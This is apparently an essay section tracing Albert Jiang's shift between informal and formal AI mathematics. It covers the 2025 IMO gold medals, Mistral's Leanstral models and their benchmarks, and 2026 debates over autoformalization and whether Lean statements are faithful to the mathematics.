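Jiang said in the post that he was thinking of writing an essay on formal mathematics after AlphaProof. The next essay on his blog, *Thoughts*, came four months later and explained why he now worked on informal reasoning. It does not mention AlphaProof or AlphaGeometry, but it cites OpenAI's o1, released in the meantime, as a model that had made specialised research obsolete. OpenAI's model may therefore have influenced his change of direction more than AlphaProof did, although he did not say so.

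### Gold medals without Lean, July 2025

The following summer, two companies reached gold level with systems that wrote their proofs in natural language. An experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems and earned 35 points. Three former medallists graded each proof and had to agree on the score, according to the announcement quoted by Simon Willison. Asher (2025) told Lean users in *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* that the model had used no outside tools and had worked for about as long as the contestants. Google DeepMind then announced that a version of Gemini had also solved five problems, purely in natural language.

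Lean was still used at the IMO, where the start-up Harmonic and the Chinese company ByteDance both submitted Lean proofs. But as Rute observed, Lean was no longer the only way to do well there, which had been a major selling point in 2024.

DeepMind's July 2025 result supports Jiang's December 2024 bet on informal training more clearly than any other contest result. A model trained this way scored higher than AlphaProof had, in hours instead of days and without anyone translating the problems. The change of method is especially informative because DeepMind already had a strong Lean prover and still entered a general model.

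DeepMind's reasons for the switch to a general model are less clear. When the AlphaProof paper appeared in November 2025, a forum user asked in a thread Wieser had opened whether the approach had fallen short of a general model and whether DeepMind had tried it on the 2025 problems. No one in the thread answered. The switch fits Jiang's claim that developers follow the easiest path, but a company might also enter a general model because it has one to sell.

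The gold medals count against his doubts about trained verifiers. A system that writes long proofs in prose can't rely on Lean to catch mistakes, so it needs another way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Asher concluded from OpenAI's remarks that its model could check its own work much more precisely than earlier models. Neither company had explained its training in any detail, but the results suggest that informal checking had become good enough for olympiad proofs.

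The results leave open whether formal methods are necessary for the "mathematical superintelligence" that Jiang hoped for. The success of two informal systems removed the best practical argument that AI needed a proof assistant to do hard mathematics. One forum user noticed members of the AlphaProof team in DeepMind's acknowledgements and wondered whether the company had used Lean to train a checker for proofs written in prose. If so, formal mathematics would have contributed to a system that wrote no Lean in the contest, but this was only a guess.

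Rute also pointed out that the strongest open Lean provers of 2025, such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, were trained with almost the same methods as general language models. This is good evidence for Jiang's view that progress in formal mathematics depends on progress in general models.

### From contest problems to research

Every olympiad problem has a solution that a well-prepared teenager can find in a few hours, and contestants know this when they start. Kevin Buzzard argued in 2024 that the problems also need only a small, well-defined set of techniques, which never includes calculus or group theory. Research can take years, and in Buzzard's field, number theory, Lean still lacked the definitions needed to state the interesting conjectures. Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences had made a related point about AlphaGeometry in the institute's *AI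 at the Olympiad*, calling the discovery of new mathematics the "steeper challenge".

Others expected the gap to close sooner. Timothy Gowers, who helped grade AlphaProof's solutions, thought it a fairly safe bet that a useful research tool was not far away. Morrison said that mathematicians working on a large problem often think of a smaller statement that would help if it were true, and that such a tool could save them a lot of time by simply answering "yes", even if nobody could understand its proof.

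The mathematician Will Sawin proposed a direct test using a public list of open problems associated with Paul Erdős, which then had 573 entries. Many of the problems have short, elementary statements that are fairly easy to write in Lean. In May 2026 DeepMind presented AlphaProof Nexus, which solved nine of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted, including two that had been open for 56 years. The Decoder reported that it also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The computing cost a few hundred dollars per problem.

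Those success rates are about 3% and 9%, but nobody had answered these questions before, and there was no guarantee that a solution was within reach. Gowers and Morrison had been proved right about the pace less than two years after AlphaProof's silver medal. Buzzard's point about definitions is harder to test this way, because problems chosen for their simple statements mostly don't involve it. Nexus also settled a 15-year-old question in algebraic geometry, so it was not limited to elementary puzzles.

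Nexus also combines the formal and informal approaches that had competed at the olympiad. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model, writes the proof steps in Lean and uses Lean's error messages to correct them. Aarhus University, where one of the paper's authors works, says the strongest research systems of both kinds are now mostly agents built on leading general models. Jiang argued in 2024 that mathematics would need such models whichever approach won.

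## His return to formal mathematics, 2025 and 2026

In *mathematical superintelligence*, his December 2024 essay about moving to informal reasoning, Jiang wrote that he still advised on formal projects. On 12 June 2025, he was scheduled for an hour-long slot at Big Proof, a workshop about formalising mathematics at scale, at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge. In the one-sentence abstract for *The realist's guide to AI for formal maths research* (Jiang, 2025), he proposed to discuss "as a realist" the incentives that drive this research in industry and academia, where they conflict and how they might align.

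He had touched on the subject in his 2024 essay and in his Lean forum exchange with Kim Morrison about turning research demonstrations into usable tools. The abstract contains no forecast.

### A formal team at Mistral

On 29 September 2025 Jiang announced on the same forum that Mistral was starting a formal mathematics team, following a $2 billion funding round. In *AI for formal math researcher at Mistral AI*, Jiang (2025) described the goal as a prover, an autoformalizer and an automatic proof agent "all in one model". The systems from his doctorate, such as Draft, Sketch, and Prove, had split this work between several programs. Jiang offered each recruit hundreds of GPUs and the freedom to publish. Jason Rute, who had analysed AlphaProof for Lean users a year earlier, was already on the team.

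The announcement came two months after general models had reached gold-medal level at the olympiad without Lean. Jiang had expected developers to turn to formal methods once informal training ran short of good signals. The new team is weak evidence that this had happened, because he mentioned the money but gave no technical reason, and the person leading the work had wanted to do it all along.

Jiang's speaker biography, published by Ingeniøren in 2026, lists three aims for his research: "planet-scale autoformalization", collaboration between people and AI, and superintelligence "safe and aligned by design". It doesn't define these phrases or give dates for them. The closest explanation of "safe by design" is in the organisers' description of a keynote that Jiang was due to share on 4 November 2026 with Fabrizio Montesi, a computer scientist at the University of Southern Denmark. In *AI and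 Formal Methods* (2026), the organisers look forward to AI systems that write programs and prove that the programs work. This would guarantee much less than an aligned superintelligence, because a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and someone still has to write a specification that captures what people want.

### How Leanstral learns

Jiang's team released its first model, Leanstral, on 16 March 2026, according to Mistral AI's *Leanstral* (2026). In the announcement, Mistral AI presented it as a step towards coding agents that prove their own programs correct, so that people can state what they want instead of debugging machine-written code. Leanstral 1.5 followed at the end of June. The team signed its launch post collectively, so the claims in it are not necessarily in Jiang's words.

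Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) describes three stages of training, the last of which is reinforcement learning on two kinds of task. In one, the model must prove or disprove a given statement, as AlphaProof did. It submits an attempt, reads Lean's error messages and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of budget.

In the other kind of practice, the model works like a programmer in a folder of files, editing them, running commands and using Lean to see which goals remain. When the record of its work grows too long, the system compresses it and the model continues. Finally, a checking program confirms that the files prove the required theorems. Both kinds of practice use the guaranteed signal that Jiang valued in 2023, and the second lets the model build a long proof through many small corrections.

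### What the scores show

Leanstral 1.5 solved every problem in the validation and test sets of miniF2F, so the benchmark can no longer measure improvement. Less than four years earlier, the best system from Jiang's doctorate had failed on most of the test problems.

Leanstral 1.5 solved 587 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set of formally stated problems from the Putnam competition, for about $4 each, leaving 85 unsolved. The team gave the model eight attempts at each problem and varied the number of tokens, or pieces of text, it could use per attempt.

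| Token limit per attempt | Problems solved | Share of 672 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 44 | 7% |
| 200,000 | 244 | 36% |
| 1 million | 493 | 73% |
| 4 million | 587 | 87% |

The model is the same in every row, yet the score rises thirteenfold. Anyone who compares provers from different years therefore needs to know how much computing each used. More computing still helped at the top of the range, where the last fourfold increase let the model solve 94 of the 179 remaining problems.

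Price is probably the better sign of progress here. Mistral's team estimated that Seed-Prover 1.5, which solved seven fewer problems than Leanstral, cost $300 or more per problem. Some other provers ranked higher than Leanstral, but they either received guidance in ordinary language or cost far more to run.

Leanstral is cheap partly because it uses only about 6.5 billion of its 119 billion parameters for each token. But all of them must fit in memory, and Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B* gives instructions for running the model locally on four GPUs, much more hardware than the laptop Jiang had in mind in 2023.

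The scores fall as the mathematics becomes more advanced. Leanstral 1.5 solved 87% of a set of graduate-level algebra problems and 34% of a set at PhD level. The team also built a test called FLTEval from real contributions to Kevin Buzzard's project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which require new definitions as well as proofs. The first Leanstral scored 21.9 with one attempt, for $18, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 39.6 for $1,650. Each doubling of the first Leanstral's attempts, up to sixteen, added fewer points (4.4, 3.0, 1.7 and then 0.9), although the announcement called the improvement linear. Leanstral 1.5 scored 28.9 with one attempt and needed eight to pass Opus, reaching 43.2 for a seventh of the cost.

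The team also tried the newer model on software, using a tool to translate Rust programs from 57 repositories into Lean. Leanstral guessed what each piece of code should do, stated that as a formal property and tried to prove it. If four attempts failed, it tried to disprove the property. It flagged 47 violated properties, of which 11 pointed to real bugs, five of them previously unreported. In one bug, a function added 1 to the largest number a 64-bit integer can hold, which crashed the program or silently corrupted its data.

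Lean's checking is reliable, so most of the other 36 alarms probably came from faulty formal statements, either because the model had guessed the wrong property or because the translation from Rust had changed something that mattered.

### When the model must write the theorem itself

PutnamBench and miniF2F give AI systems theorems that people have already translated into Lean. In *AIProver*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) instead gave the systems 771 theorems with proofs in ordinary language and asked for complete Lean versions. Of these, 700 came from the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant, and 71 from a textbook on bounded arithmetic. The researchers chose material with no public Lean version that the systems could copy.

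Lean can check whether the result compiles, but not whether it means the same as the original. To check the meaning, the group used two leading language models as judges. Each judge compared the Lean text with the Mizar original where there was one, then translated the Lean back into English and compared that with the English source. A formalisation had to pass every comparison. The judges can make mistakes, and the test does not measure whether the Lean proof follows the original argument.

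The table gives the share of theorems on which each system succeeded at least once in four attempts.

| System | Compiled | Correct statement with full proof |
|---|---|---|
| Leanstral 1.5 with plain tools | 27.4% | 12.6% |
| Leanstral 1.5 in the group's starting setup | 57.6% | 15.7% |
| Leanstral 1.5 in an improved setup | 84.4% | 22.6% |
| AIProver (Leanstral 1.5 after further training) | 94.8% | 36.7% |
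| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 92.2% | 41.9% |
| Claude Code with AIProver as a helper | 100% | 79.8% |

In the starting setup, Leanstral stated the theorem correctly on 19.8% of the problems and also completed the proof on 15.7%. It usually proved the theorems it stated correctly, so its low score comes mainly from translation. In 2022, Codex had translated 25.3% of a much easier set of problems correctly. Claude Opus 5 is also weak at translation, with more than half of its compiling results failing the other tests.

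The middle rows of the table show the effect of the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and decides what happens after each step. The group had an AI coding agent rewrite the harness repeatedly and kept the versions that scored better. This raised Leanstral's result from 15.7% to 22.6% without changing the model. Further training improved the result more, and outsiders could do it only because Mistral had published the model's weights. Jiang had complained in 2023 that closed models prevented this kind of research.

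### Autoformalization at scale

By then, working mathematicians were reporting far better results. In October, Scott Armstrong, who works on partial differential equations in Paris, wrote that formalising research mathematics had gone "from possible to easy" in six months (*Autoformalization is now very easy*, 2026). He and collaborators had formalised the Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem, a classic result about the equations of fluid flow, in roughly 48 hours and 414,000 lines of Lean. Formalising a 145-page paper of his own took about 36 hours.

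Armstrong used Claude and GPT models on $200 subscriptions. One model acts as manager and maps which statements depend on which. The project then freezes the most important statements in Lean so that no agent can change them. Up to a dozen cheaper agents write the proofs. He estimates that the cheapest model gets about 80% of its work right, and stronger models repair the rest.

Armstrong's experience is compatible with the low scores in Jana and colleagues' test. He is an expert who picked the theorems and supplied several written accounts of them, and his agents ran for days. Jana and colleagues' systems worked alone and cost around a dollar or two per attempt. But elaborate preparation is becoming less necessary. In November, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor's *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* offered a basic set of prompts for any paper under 150 pages that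 needs only Lean's main library, Mathlib. They had needed special workflows for the same job in February and March.

An internal Claude model completed the largest single result, a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in eleven days in August 2026. Asher (2026) wrote in *Formalize everything, now!* that the proof has about 13 million lines, compared with 2.5 million in all of Mathlib, and that people contributed only the one-line statement. Jana and colleagues describe the mathematicians as more involved.

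These figures give some idea of what "planet-scale" might mean. Asher quotes Jared Duker Lichtman's estimate that a Lean version of everything mathematicians have proved would be about 10 billion lines long. That is about 770 times the length of the Fermat proof. A single system working at the same speed would need 23 years, but many systems working in parallel could finish much sooner if their work fitted together. Anthropic's proof is a poor start in that respect, because it establishes background results only in the special cases it needs.

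The large-scale translation Jiang hopes for is much closer than it was when he ran his first experiments in 2022. But general models from Anthropic and OpenAI have produced the most impressive work. This fits his argument that mathematics needs the best available models, and it leaves Mistral competing mainly on price and openness.

### Does the formal statement say what it should?

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard explained how far such code can be trusted in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries.

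A formal statement can also be subtly wrong. Buzzard gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. A Lean user would spot this at once, but the statement of the classification of finite simple groups that the company Axiom has formally proved is much harder to inspect, because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it.

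Buzzard does not expect the OpenAI results to fail such checks, and he considers Lean code valuable evidence once someone has done the checking. His objection is more serious for a library than for training data. Thor had learned from imperfect translations, but later proofs in a library build on earlier definitions, so one wrong definition can spoil everything that depends on it.

### The case against hurrying

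Even a correct formalisation can be useless. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support that goal but warn that a rushed effort would probably do "lasting damage". Their main example is a formalisation of sphere packing in higher dimensions by the company Math, Inc. The mathematicians already working on the project tried to clean up the machine's code for the eight-dimensional case, found this more trouble than it was worth and started again, still with a lot of help from AI. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues expect the Fermat proof to have little lasting use either. Nobody seriously doubted these theorems, so the value of formalising them lay in producing code that others could build on.

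They acknowledge that certainty matters more for new results. They call the written proof of OpenAI's finite-time blow-up solution to the Navier–Stokes equations mostly incomprehensible, but the Lean version left little doubt that it was correct.

Asher, who wants to formalise everything now, draws a different lesson from the same waste, which is that background theory should be formalised once, in a central public library. Currently, every group that needs such background builds its own version. For example, OpenAI's disproof of a conjecture about unit distances rests on class field theory, a branch of number theory that Mathlib lacked. A formalisation that assumed two results from that theory took about 33,000 lines, and one that assumed nothing took 1.2 million.

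Avigad and colleagues also want a shared library, so the disagreement is about speed and care. Their warning about discarded code is based on actual cases. Their larger claim that a failed effort could set the field back by decades is harder to support, because models that can write a million lines in days may soon be able to rewrite them well.

### Missing definitions

Wenda Li told Lean users in 2023 that definitions were the hardest part of mathematics for a model. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. Human experts wrote Lean statements for 341 results from 24 advanced sources, choosing material that Mathlib did not directly cover. Each AI system received the statement and an ordinary-language proof, and had to build whatever else the formal proof needed, with a budget of at most $200 per task.

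OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 281 tasks. All nine models solved the same 129 tasks, and 59 tasks went unsolved. Astra introduced new definitions in 73% of its solutions, and 94% of its working proof code was supporting material rather than proofs of the target theorems. The longer Astra's solution to a task, the fewer other models solved that task (a rank correlation of −0.84), while the field of mathematics made little difference.

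Building the missing theory is therefore still what makes formalisation hard, but for the best model it is now more an expense than an absolute barrier. People wrote and checked the target statements for the test, so the models did not have to do that work, which is the part that worries Buzzard.

Arnal and colleagues also measured how much the models depend on Lean. On 72 of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 or 44 with its full set of tools, but only four when it couldn't run Lean and read its errors. On the 230 tasks with a single gap to fill, it solved 71% as an agent and under 3% when it had to write the whole answer in one go. The models of late 2026 write research-level formal proofs mainly by checking their attempts with a tool like Lean and correcting the errors, which is what Jiang's team trained Leanstral to do.
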